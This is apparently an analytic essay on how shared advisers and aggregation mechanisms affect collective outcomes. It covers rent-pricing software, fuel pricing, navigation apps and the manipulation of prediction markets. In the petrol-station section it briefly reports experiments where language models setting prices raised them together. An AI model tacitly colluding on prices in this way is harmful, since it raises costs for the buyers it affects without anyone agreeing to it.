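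Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic network contains a simple one. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts they didn't follow, and the simulation favoured posts that others had already reposted. The version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. Inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same number and 1 means that one user has them all. The most popular user's follower count fell from 203 to 56. So the engagement ranking was responsible for much of the concentration of followers.

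It was only partly responsible. Users had about 7 followers on average, and the most-followed account still had eight times as many as a typical one. Users were as divided by party as before, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger. A version that promoted constructive posts weakened that link and slightly increased contact between the parties, but it concentrated attention a little more because a few posts scored highest. None of the six changes tested improved every outcome.

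One language model played all 500 simulated people in the main runs, so any habit of that model, such as a tendency to favor confident political posts, would appear in every user. Two other models produced the same broad patterns, which makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation but does not show that real people would behave this way. Still, a city could let residents choose among a hundred feeds for its budget debate and find that the same few accounts led most of the feeds.

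One advantage of central ranking is that outsiders can measure its effects more easily. A regulator could require a large platform to keep a random group of new users off the algorithm from their first day, before it had influenced whom they followed, and compare them with everyone else. Reliably detecting a 2-point shift takes about 10,000 people in each group. A ranker with only 5,000 users could not run that test alone, so a regulator would have to pool results from many small rankers to notice that they were all shifting users in the same direction. But measurement does not prevent the harm, because a central ranker's owner can change its formula for everyone overnight, while a comparison like the one on X takes weeks to show the effect.

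## Shared recommendations in rents, fuel prices and traffic

In the United States, many competing landlords get daily advice on rents from one company, RealPage, and each is free to refuse it. Landlords have better reasons to question a recommendation than people scrolling through posts, because they know their buildings, lose money when they misjudge a rent, and compete for tenants. If it is true that nobody can influence everyone at once, it should be true of landlords.

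### How the rent software works

The fullest public description is the Justice Department's antitrust complaint against RealPage and several large landlords, which the Federal Register (2025) reprinted. The complaint gives one side's account, and RealPage settled before the claims were tested at trial.

According to the complaint, two of RealPage's products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, price about three million apartments using confidential data from more than 16 million. The data include the rents tenants agreed to pay after discounts, renewal terms, and rental applications. A competitor could not find most of this on a public website.

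Every night the newer product forecasts how many apartments of each type will be empty in a building and how many people will apply for them. If leasing is ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommends a new price. It also recommends one when competitors' rents have moved, even if the building's own supply and demand are in balance. To calculate the size of the change, it uses leases from the building and its competitors to estimate how many tenants each possible rent would gain or lose. It never recommends less than a minimum derived from competitors' rents, but it can recommend more than the corresponding maximum. According to the Department of Justice, a RealPage executive told one landlord that competitors' data could turn a $10 increase for the day into a $50 one.

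Each morning the building's manager can accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or choose another. Accepting is easier, because a manager can accept many recommendations at once but must reject them one by one and give a business reason each time. A RealPage pricing adviser reviews the reasons and can take a disagreement to the manager's superior. The software also has an auto-accept function, which by default approves changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week. Within those limits, the software sets the rent unless a person intervenes. RealPage trained its staff to persuade reluctant landlords to switch on auto-accept with limits of 0 percent, so that staff would later only have to argue for wider limits.

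Refusing a recommendation does not remove the software's influence either. If many leases are due to end in the same month a year from now, the software raises the price of a twelve-month lease compared with an eleven- or thirteen-month one, to avoid too many empty apartments at once. This adjustment can only raise prices. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommends, the adjustment also depends on when competitors' leases end, and it applies whether or not the manager accepted the day's recommendation.

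### How often landlords follow it

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price is within 1 percent of it. From January 2017 to June 2023, landlords accepted between 40 and 50 percent of recommendations for new leases by that definition. Nearly 60 percent of final prices were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent.

These figures are not estimates of ε, because a landlord may have intended to charge roughly the recommended rent anyway. The wider bands would also hide small effects of the software on rents. Five percent of a $1,500 rent is $75, so a landlord whom the software had persuaded to charge $25 more could fall within the band with or without the increase.

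Software that pushes all landlords in the same direction can change average rents even if they often reject its recommendations. Tenants pay the higher rents but can't refuse the recommendations themselves. A landlord may notice that a recommendation is higher than competition would normally allow, but has little reason to turn it down if nearby buildings are raising their rents too.

### What happened to rents

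*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) examines whether pricing software changed rents. It uses conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies had adopted the software and when, and combines this with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. About a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments used pricing software that year.

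Until December 2017 the market had two main suppliers of similar size, RealPage (which sold YieldStar) and Rainmaker (which sold Lease Rent Options, or LRO). RealPage then bought LRO but kept running the two systems separately, at least until the end of the period the data cover. This let Calder-Wang and Kim compare landlords who used the same system with landlords who used different ones.

Ownership of the buildings was widely dispersed. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. In the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim studied most closely, the index for building ownership was below 80, equivalent to more than 125 owners of equal size in each city. For pricing software in Seattle, it was nearly 3,000, equivalent to between three and four suppliers of equal size. American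 competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

The software made rents follow demand more closely. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged lower rents than similar landlords without it and had fewer empty apartments. In the recovery, especially from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The lower rents in the downturn are hard to explain as collusion, and they helped tenants when many were short of money. The higher rents in the recovery could have come either from a quicker response to demand or from landlords who had stopped competing.

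Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where more of the nearby buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Strong local demand would also have raised rents, but it would have filled the buildings. The share of nearby buildings using the other software made no significant difference. Higher local costs could still have produced this pattern, so they ran a more formal test.

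They estimated how renters in the ten cities choose between apartments, then asked whether the observed rents fit better with landlords who each maximize their own profit or with landlords who maximize the combined profit of everyone using the same software. When a rent increase drives a tenant to a nearby building that uses the same software, the first landlord loses the tenant but the group does not. Landlords who maximize the group's profit would therefore charge more.

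For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured combined profit among RealPage's users (a statistic of 2.93, where anything above 1.96 is significant) and among LRO's users (2.67). It could not tell whether the two groups coordinated with each other or competed. It also could not tell whether all of the merged company's users coordinated with one another in 2018 and 2019 (1.48), which makes sense if the two systems were still separate.

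### How much it cost renters

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $24.9 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019, about 1.7 percent of the average rent of $1,431 in the ten cities. Slides they presented six days after the date of the paper give $53 instead. Both figures are current, but they rest on different assumptions. For the lower figure, Calder-Wang and Kim assume that YieldStar users and LRO users each coordinated among themselves. For the higher one, they assume that the merged company would eventually coordinate all its customers. The test did not establish such coordination for the years in the data, so the lower figure is the better estimate of what had happened by 2019.

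About 4.2 million apartments use the software, so $24.9 a month for each comes to roughly $105 million, or $1.25 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its own monthly total. The true cost may be higher, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave an earlier and larger estimate of the cost, $70 a month or 4 percent of rent. This estimate is less informative because it assumed that landlords were coordinating and did not test whether they were.

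The estimated effect is fairly small partly because renters have other options. A shared adviser has less power over a market when many sellers don't consult it. When a rent increase drove tenants out of one of the large, professionally managed buildings in the data, 79 percent of them moved to a rental outside the data and only 21 percent moved to another building in it.

### Coordination or better information

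Calder-Wang and Kim's test shows only that rents looked more like those set by landlords acting together than by landlords acting alone. It does not show that anyone agreed to fix rents. Calder-Wang and Kim say they do not detect an act of coordination, and they had no access to the software's code.

Such rents could arise without anyone intending them. By the study's estimates, a typical building loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants if it raises its rent by 1 percent on its own, but if all the buildings in the data raise rents by 1 percent together, they lose only 1.3 percent. If software raises rents at many competing buildings at the same time and measures how many tenants leave, it will find that few do, because the alternatives have become more expensive too. The software would then underestimate how many tenants each building would lose by raising its rent alone, and would recommend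 higher rents to all of them. Calder-Wang and Kim list such errors among the possible causes, along with software designed to maximize the buildings' combined profit.

Landlords may also have coordinated directly. The Justice Department's complaint describes landlords who called competitors to ask about their rents, shared online documents and asked one another about planned increases. YieldStar and LRO users met separately, so conversations at those meetings could have produced coordination within each group but not between the two groups.

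Another possibility is that the software simply gave landlords better information. A landlord who learns that nearby buildings are almost full can sensibly raise the rent, even without expecting others to follow. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, points out that pooled information can change prices in this way without collusion. It develops a method for separating rents that better information could explain from rents that landlords could sustain only by threatening to punish anyone who undercut the others.

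The empty apartments may also have an innocent explanation. In an article for PYMNTS, the economists Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol argue that a landlord who rents an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it for more later, so leaving some apartments empty for a while can make sense. This explains vacancies at a single building better than it explains why vacancies increase with the number of neighbours using the same software.

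Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for antitrust law, but less for the question of whether one source can influence a whole population. If either coordination or pooled information raised the rents, a single company's advice affected prices in thousands of separately managed buildings, and most of the tenants had probably never heard of the company.

### What the settlement changed

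The Justice Department and RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 in which RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved it, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, May 19, 2026). North Carolina's own case against RealPage was still going on at the time, according to WSOC-TV.

Some of the terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) make it easier for landlords to refuse recommendations. Landlords who want auto-accept must now choose its limits themselves, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting recommendations or make recommendations harder to reject. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations fall as far below the market range as they can rise above it.

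Other terms make the advice to competing landlords less similar. With narrow exceptions, RealPage can no longer use other owners' confidential data to calculate a building's recommended rent. It can still train its models on such data, but only if they are at least twelve months old and do not come from active leases. It also cannot apply the same artificial demand curve to buildings with different owners in the same metropolitan area. That rule directly addresses correlated advice, which adding more brands of software might not do.

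The settlement leaves one company advising a large part of the market. However, the landlord Willow Bridge's proposed settlement would forbid it from agreeing with other landlords to use a particular pricing product (Department of Justice, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2026).

Renters brought their own case against RealPage and dozens of landlords, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). If the $25 estimate is correct, the money equals about three and a half months of the extra rent, while the settlements cover leases over seven years.

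The case provides some support for central systems. Because so many landlords used one supplier, a single court order could change the advice they all received. If a hundred small suppliers had given similar advice, the government would have had to find and sue many of them. But the same concentration also gave RealPage its influence, and landlords had used its software for well over a decade before the government sued in 2024.

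### Petrol stations with their own software

Prices can also rise when sellers do not appear to share a source. Calder-Wang and Kim describe a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu of German petrol stations that began to use pricing algorithms. Prices rose at stations with one local competitor but not at those with none. If the software had only made stations better at judging demand, those without competitors should have gained too. The difference suggests that the algorithms weakened competition. Assad and colleagues also found that in markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

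This can happen without any communication. Suppose that two stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a profit of 8 cents a litre, and so earn 800 euros each. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts enough drivers to sell 15,000 litres, it earns 900 euros a day. Once the other station matches the cut, both sell 10,000 litres again at a profit of 6 cents, and each earns 600 euros. If the other station takes a week to respond, the first earns an extra 700 euros in that time. If the other station's software responds within minutes, the first gains almost nothing and then earns 200 euros a day less than before for as long as prices stay low. Programs at both stations that try out different prices can learn that price cuts reduce their profits.

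The German study is weaker evidence about independent algorithms, and therefore about decentralization, than it first appears. Assad and colleagues had no records of which stations used algorithms, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two neighbouring stations might have bought their software from the same company. However, learning programs have raised prices in simulated markets, and some experimenters have found similar behaviour when language models set prices against each other.

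### How a new road can slow everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer, even if each driver chooses their own best route. This can happen without collusion or a shared adviser.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning. The northern route starts on a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has a wide road first and a narrow one second, with the same travel times. Drivers split evenly between the two routes, because if one had more traffic it would be slower and some drivers would switch. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 drivers, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

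Now the town builds a shortcut from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and driving it takes almost no time. The first driver to use it can take both narrow roads and arrive in about 40 minutes. Others follow, and once all 4,000 drivers use the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either of the old routes would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Each journey is now 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut, which adds up to 1,000 hours each morning.

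A central system that assigned routes could cut the average journey to 64.7 minutes, the lowest possible, by sending 500 drivers over the shortcut and dividing the other 3,500 between the old routes. But the 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5, so the system would need either the power to enforce its assignments or drivers willing to accept the slower routes. If the town instead closed the shortcut, every journey would take 65 minutes. That one rule would achieve nearly the same average without giving anyone the power to tell individual drivers where to go.

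A system that only makes suggestions would achieve part of the gain. Suppose an app asks its users to avoid the shortcut and splits them evenly between the old routes, and half of all drivers comply. The average journey falls from 80 minutes to 67.5, but drivers who comply take 75 minutes, while those who ignore the advice take only 60. The town benefits when people follow the advice, but each person who follows it would save time by ignoring it.

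### What navigation apps do to real cities

Research on navigation apps suggests that they can help their users, but the effect on a city depends on how many people follow them. In *Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Neha Arora, Theophile Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app cut its users' travel time by 6.5 percent and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent. Among users whose route the app changed, the time saving was 12.5 percent. Google was evaluating its own product, and the simulation used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic. The savings are also for the app's users, not for other drivers or people who live on the streets it recommends.

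In *How Routing Strategies Impact Urban Emissions*, Giuliano Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) simulated traffic across a whole road network. Total emissions were highest when either every vehicle or no vehicle followed a navigation app. They were lower when about half the vehicles followed the app and the rest took somewhat random routes, apparently because the drivers who ignored the app kept some traffic off the roads it recommended.

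Both results come from simulations, so neither measures steering the way the experiment on X did. To test it directly, researchers would need to change the advice in some cities or districts but not others, because changing it for a few drivers would barely alter congestion for everyone else.

### Two failures that need different remedies

A shared source can send too many people the same way. Suppose that, before the town builds its shortcut, one app sends all 4,000 drivers north because that route was faster yesterday. Each journey takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, while the empty southern route would take 45. More apps would help if each picked a route at random. With k apps that have equal shares of the drivers, the average journey would then take 65 + 20/k minutes, which is 75 for two apps and 67 for ten. If all the apps use the same traffic data and make the same choice, the average stays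 at 85.

Separate choices can also produce a bad collective result when every adviser is independent and gives each person good advice. Once the town has its shortcut, ten competing apps that each look for their users' fastest route will all recommend it, and everyone's trip will take 80 minutes. Adding an eleventh app would not make the trip shorter. Something similar happened in the American stock-market crash of May 2010, when automated traders reacted to one another and deepened a sudden fall in prices.

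The evidence on rents better fits a failure caused by a shared source, because the signs of coordination appeared among users of the same software and not between users of different software. Making the advice less similar is therefore a reasonable remedy, and the settlement partly requires it. If the German stations' algorithms were truly separate, breaking up a supplier would not help, but limiting how often stations may change their prices might. A station that cut its price would then keep its extra customers for longer before a competitor could respond.

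The city that averages its residents' budgets could suffer either failure. If one company's advisers all favour parks, spending shifts towards parks, and a greater variety of advisers would reduce the effect. But suppose every resident wants both a new sewer and repairs to their own street. An independent and perfectly loyal adviser could point out that one resident's budget barely affects the sewer, which the others will presumably fund, and recommend putting everything into the street. If all ten thousand residents follow that advice, the city gets no sewer. A council could prevent this by setting aside money for the sewer before residents divide the rest.

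## Whether prediction markets resist a rich or informed minority

Someone who discovers that every resident's adviser overrates parks gains almost nothing by correcting one budget out of ten thousand. A prediction market would pay that person for the discovery. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event is 80 percent likely expects to profit by buying at 60 cents, and the purchase pushes the price up. Officials can read the price as a rough probability and treat it as advice. But traders who risk more money move the price further, whereas the city's average counts all residents equally.

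### How bets become a probability

In most financial markets a buyer needs a seller, so a person who knows something about an obscure question may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule replaces the other trader with a program that always offers both sides, using a sponsor's money. If the program has sold y contracts that pay on "yes" and n that pay on "no", it calculates

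C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a "yes" contract is e^(y/b)/(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy "yes". The sponsor chooses b, the market's liquidity, and a larger b makes the price harder to move.

Raising the price from p to p′ therefore costs b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). Going from 50 to 70 percent costs b ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51b. If b is $10,000, a trader pays $5,108 for 8,473 contracts, an average of 60 cents each. The sponsor of a market that starts at 50 percent can lose at most b ln 2, or $6,931. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets using Hanson's rule were more accurate than markets where people traded with one another.

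Suppose a city will order flood defences if a market puts the chance of the river passing a certain level at 70 percent. The true chance is 50 percent, but a contractor who wants the order buys contracts until the price reaches 70. They cost $5,108 and are worth $4,236 on average, so the contractor expects to lose $872. A hydrologist who knows the true chance can then push the price back to 50 by buying 8,473 "no" contracts for $3,365. These are also worth $4,236 on average, so the hydrologist expects to gain what the contractor expects to lose. In a 2009 model by Hanson and Ryan Oprea, the prospect of such gains attracts informed traders, and a manipulator can make the price more accurate.

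The argument holds only if the hydrologist exists, has $3,365 to spare, and trades before the city decides. The hydrologist must also recognize the contractor's purchase as a push, not as a sign that the contractor knows something about the river. The expected loss must also be large enough to deter the contractor. If the order is worth $1 million, a contractor with enough cash could repeat the push a thousand times and still expect to come out ahead. Finally, traders must be unable to change the river's level, and somebody must report it honestly.

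### What happened when researchers moved prices

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether prices recover from manipulation on Manifold, a website whose users bet a platform currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. Its prices are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, events priced at about 40 percent have happened about 40 percent of the time. In 817 markets, on subjects from elections to artificial intelligence, the researchers chose at random whether to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5, or do nothing, so their bets contained no information about the events.

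The bets created a 10-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty, so more than half of the distortion remained. Some markets recovered faster than others.

| Share of the gap gone after a week, in Rasooly and Rozzi | Yes, or above the median | No, or below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Question also on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
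| Volume of trade in the previous day | 51% | 19% |
| Total volume of trade | 31% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level. Still, we would expect this pattern if traders treat the price itself as evidence, because people who can look up an independent estimate on Metaculus have less need to learn from a price that someone has pushed up or down.

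The prizes were not the main reason for the slow recovery. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars. The gap narrowed over six days but did not close. Among markets with recent trading, 43 percent of the gap disappeared, compared with 51 percent in the charity markets. The average push cost $15.72.

The size of the push probably mattered more. In the flood market, undoing a 5-point push from 50 percent would earn the hydrologist about $50, compared with $872 for undoing the 20-point push. Small distortions are hardly worth correcting and also look plausible, so a patient manipulator could make a series of modest bets. The markets the researchers bet in were small, with 27 traders on average at the time, so the results may not carry over to a national election. Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a push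 of the same size could last longer in a very large market, because reversing it would cost more, but nobody has tested this.

Prices can also stay wrong when nobody is manipulating them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and points out that correcting this error requires informed traders who are willing to trade.

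### Misleading the people who read the price

A distorted price does harm only if somebody acts on it, so Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, added a separate group of forecasters who watched the trading. Eight traders bought and sold an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private hint that was right two times in three. One favourable hint implied a value of 67. If the traders pooled all eight hints and six were favourable, the implied value was 94. The forecasters received no hints and divided their money between the two outcomes.

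Without manipulators, average prices correlated at 0.69 with the values implied by all the hints together, or 0.59 when the traders had more cash. The forecasters used those prices to do better than chance. In a third session, the researchers added a manipulator to most rounds. This person knew the true outcome, held a third of all the money, and earned more when the forecasters put more on the wrong outcome. The correlation fell to 0.02. Experienced forecasters did no better than chance, and novices tended to bet against the truth (a correlation of −0.51).

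The expected loss that should deter manipulators did not appear in this experiment. They made a profit in almost 70 percent of the rounds, even though trading losses would not have counted against them, while the ordinary traders lost 9 percent on average.

Earlier laboratory experiments had found the opposite. In one by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, some traders received a bonus for high prices, but the other traders knew this and allowed for it. In another, led by Oprea, manipulators received a bonus when observers predicted a particular value, and the observers' forecasts were just as accurate as before. The manipulators in both experiments bore their own trading losses, and each could leave the expensive trades needed to move the price to the others. Deck and colleagues used a single, well-funded manipulator, and they say they slanted the design in the manipulator's favour. They also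 ran only one session of each kind. Their result shows that a market can fail under heavy manipulation, but it doesn't show how often real markets fail this way.

Historical cases also look reassuring. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied more than a century of attempts to manipulate election markets and concluded that prices moved but quickly returned to their earlier levels. But Rasooly and Rozzi point out that nobody can observe where those prices would have gone without the manipulation. Placing bets at random avoids this problem.

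Deck and colleagues found one useful defence against manipulation, which was to look at the offers to buy and sell that no one had yet accepted. These remained informative after prices no longer were, because the manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of offers. The most successful forecasters paid attention to these open offers. A manipulator who knew this could presumably place misleading offers as well.

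Officials who know about manipulation may also go wrong by trusting the market too little. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone had a similar effect and led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. Someone who wants a city to ignore an inconvenient forecast may therefore only need to spread a rumour that others have manipulated the price.

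### The minority that sets the price

In the month before the 2024 American election, half the election traders on Kalshi, a regulated exchange, were under 30, and 86 percent were men. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) used anonymized Kalshi records to examine whether this demographic skew biased prices. People who traded only once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. An active minority betting for profit outweighed a larger number of people who seem to have bet on the candidate they liked.

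Crane and Strumpf also compared forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In the presidential race, markets without a tight limit on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That comparison rests on one event, which Donald Trump won. The markets had given him better odds than the models did, but any source that favoured him would have scored well, whatever its reasons. The evidence about who traded, and how, is more informative. Kalshi also did worse than a polling model on 24 House races, where people had traded less than $250,000 in total.

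Capping what each person can bet is an obvious way to restrain a rich minority. PredictIt, an exchange with a cap of $850 per contract, scored 0.219 in 2024, between the other markets and the polling models. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36 percent of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58 percent. Crane and Strumpf think the cap kept profit-seeking traders from betting enough to correct the effect of these loyalties on prices. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the opposite concern, noting that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets with strict limits, where no single trader could move prices very far.

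In 2024, a French citizen bet $45 million on Trump through Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, and temporarily raised Trump's odds there. The economist Rajiv Sethi at first thought manipulation was the likely explanation for Trump's high price, but withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive were known. An official looking at the price in October could not have known whether a confident forecaster or a wealthy supporter had raised it.

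Skill on Polymarket is also concentrated. According to The Jerusalem Post, Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues analysed 1.72 million accounts and found that roughly 3 percent of traders are responsible for most price discovery, the process by which new information reaches the price. That would still be about 50,000 accounts, although one person can hold several. Profits are more concentrated. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of profitable users took 76.5 percent of all gains.

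Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and stopped trading after it. Crypto.news reports that, per dollar, these suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did. If they were insiders, they made the price more accurate at other traders' expense. Insider betting becomes dangerous when the insider can influence the event, because the bet gives them a reason to bring it about.

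A small group does most of the forecasting in a prediction market, much as it would in a central statistics office. Unlike the office's staff, the group has no fixed membership, and an outsider who thinks it is wrong can bet against it without permission. But a city council can't summon an anonymous trader to explain a forecast, as it could a statistician.

### How much of the trading machines do

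Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) counted accounts that placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. From September 2025 to August 2026, they made up 0.5 percent of accounts, 63 percent of trades and 28 percent of the money traded. By August, bots were on at least one side of 49 percent of the money matched, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

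Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, uses a method that detects automation rather than AI, so it would count a short script but miss an AI that trades twice a week. Nobody has published a reliable count of how much trading language models do. That trading is probably growing. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers deploy AI agents to trade event contracts. If many such agents run on a few models with correlated errors, a market could have thousands of traders but few who would notice a shared mistake.

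For now, machines dominate the fastest markets. They accounted for 55 percent of the money in the last fifteen minutes before a contract settled, but 16 percent when more than a week remained, the range that matters for most policy. They were not clearly better traders, either. In nine days of short-lived markets in August, they lost slightly as a group to everyone else, even before fees.

A prediction market can have heavy trading even when few people are ready to correct its prices. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, made up a quarter of Polymarket's activity over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). Attention also varies by topic. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that people who mainly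 bet on sports made a median of 69 trades in six weeks, while those who mainly bet on politics made 13.

### Changing the outcome instead of the price

A trader can also profit by changing the outcome the market forecasts. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how a trader can exploit this contract by buying "up" and then buying Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to raise its price. If the price is close to where it started, a brief rise is enough to win the bet, even if the price falls back afterwards.

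After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was close to even. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, which should not have happened if the trades had reflected real news. About 1,600 windows had unusually heavy late trading. When that trading went against a side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows.

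Heavy late selling would overturn some bets whatever its motive, so comparing contracts gives better evidence. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but order flow rose by only about 7 percent at its close, with no detectable effect on the price. A longer window gives ordinary trading more time to move Bitcoin away from its starting price, so a small push at the end less often decides the bet.

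Changing the rule also worked. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. That cut the effect of a push in the final ten seconds to a sixth, and late pushes stopped deciding outcomes. Over the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulators made $7.4 million in the affected windows, compared with $8,000 over the next 79 days. The researchers had picked these accounts partly for their profits, so some decline was likely anyway, but hardly one that large.

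In a typical window, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of trading on Binance, the market these bets disturbed. A city's bet on whether a park would draw 10,000 visitors on a given Saturday would be much easier to exploit, because someone could pay a few hundred people to turn up. A bet on the monthly average would be harder to manipulate.

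Prediction markets also need someone to decide what happened. Polymarket sends disputed questions to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, whose votes are weighted by the number of tokens they commit. In March 2025 this process settled on "yes" in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, although the two countries did not sign a deal until the end of April. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket said the result contradicted its users' expectations but paid no refunds. That summer, in a market with more than $200 million in trades, token-holders ruled that President Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit before July, although several news outlets had described his outfit at a NATO summit as one.

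The suit question was badly worded, and a court might have struggled with it too. The minerals case shows a weakness in the aggregation rule, which lets people vote on questions they have bet on. If enough tokens to swing a vote cost $20 million, a trader who stands to win $30 million would profit from buying the verdict even if the tokens became worthless. Traders who foresee this will bet on the likely vote instead of the event. A city that judged its own markets would avoid this problem but create a conflict of interest, because officials would be ruling on whether their own policies had worked.

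### When the price makes the decision

Hanson has proposed using markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters, through their representatives, would decide what to aim for, such as a measure of national welfare. Traders would forecast that measure under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the better forecast. If a city were considering a tram line, for example, one market would take bets on what will happen if the city builds it, and another on what will happen if it does not. Once the city had chosen, the market for the rejected option would refund its bets, because nobody can observe what would have happened under that option.

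The two prices can both be right and still mislead the city about the tram's effect. Suppose that booms and slumps are equally likely, that an index of local prosperity will stand at 100 in a boom and 80 in a slump without a tram, and that the tram would lower it by 2 points in either case. The council builds in 90 percent of booms and 10 percent of slumps, so the chance of a boom is 90 percent if it builds and 10 percent if it does not. The correct forecast is then 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 78 = 96 if it builds and 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82 if it does not. Anyone who read the difference as the tram's effect would conclude that the tram would raise the index by 14 points, when it would lower it by 2.

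This bias disappears if the price alone determines the decision and traders know everything relevant that officials know when the choice is made. It returns if officials keep a veto and have information of their own, because their approval is then evidence that the policy will work. The city could remove the bias by choosing at random in one case out of twenty, settling bets only in those cases, and following the prices in the rest. The correct forecasts in the example would then be 88 and 90, which differ by the true loss of 2. But the city would sometimes have to carry out a policy that everyone expected to fail, and traders would need winnings about twenty times as large to make research equally worthwhile.

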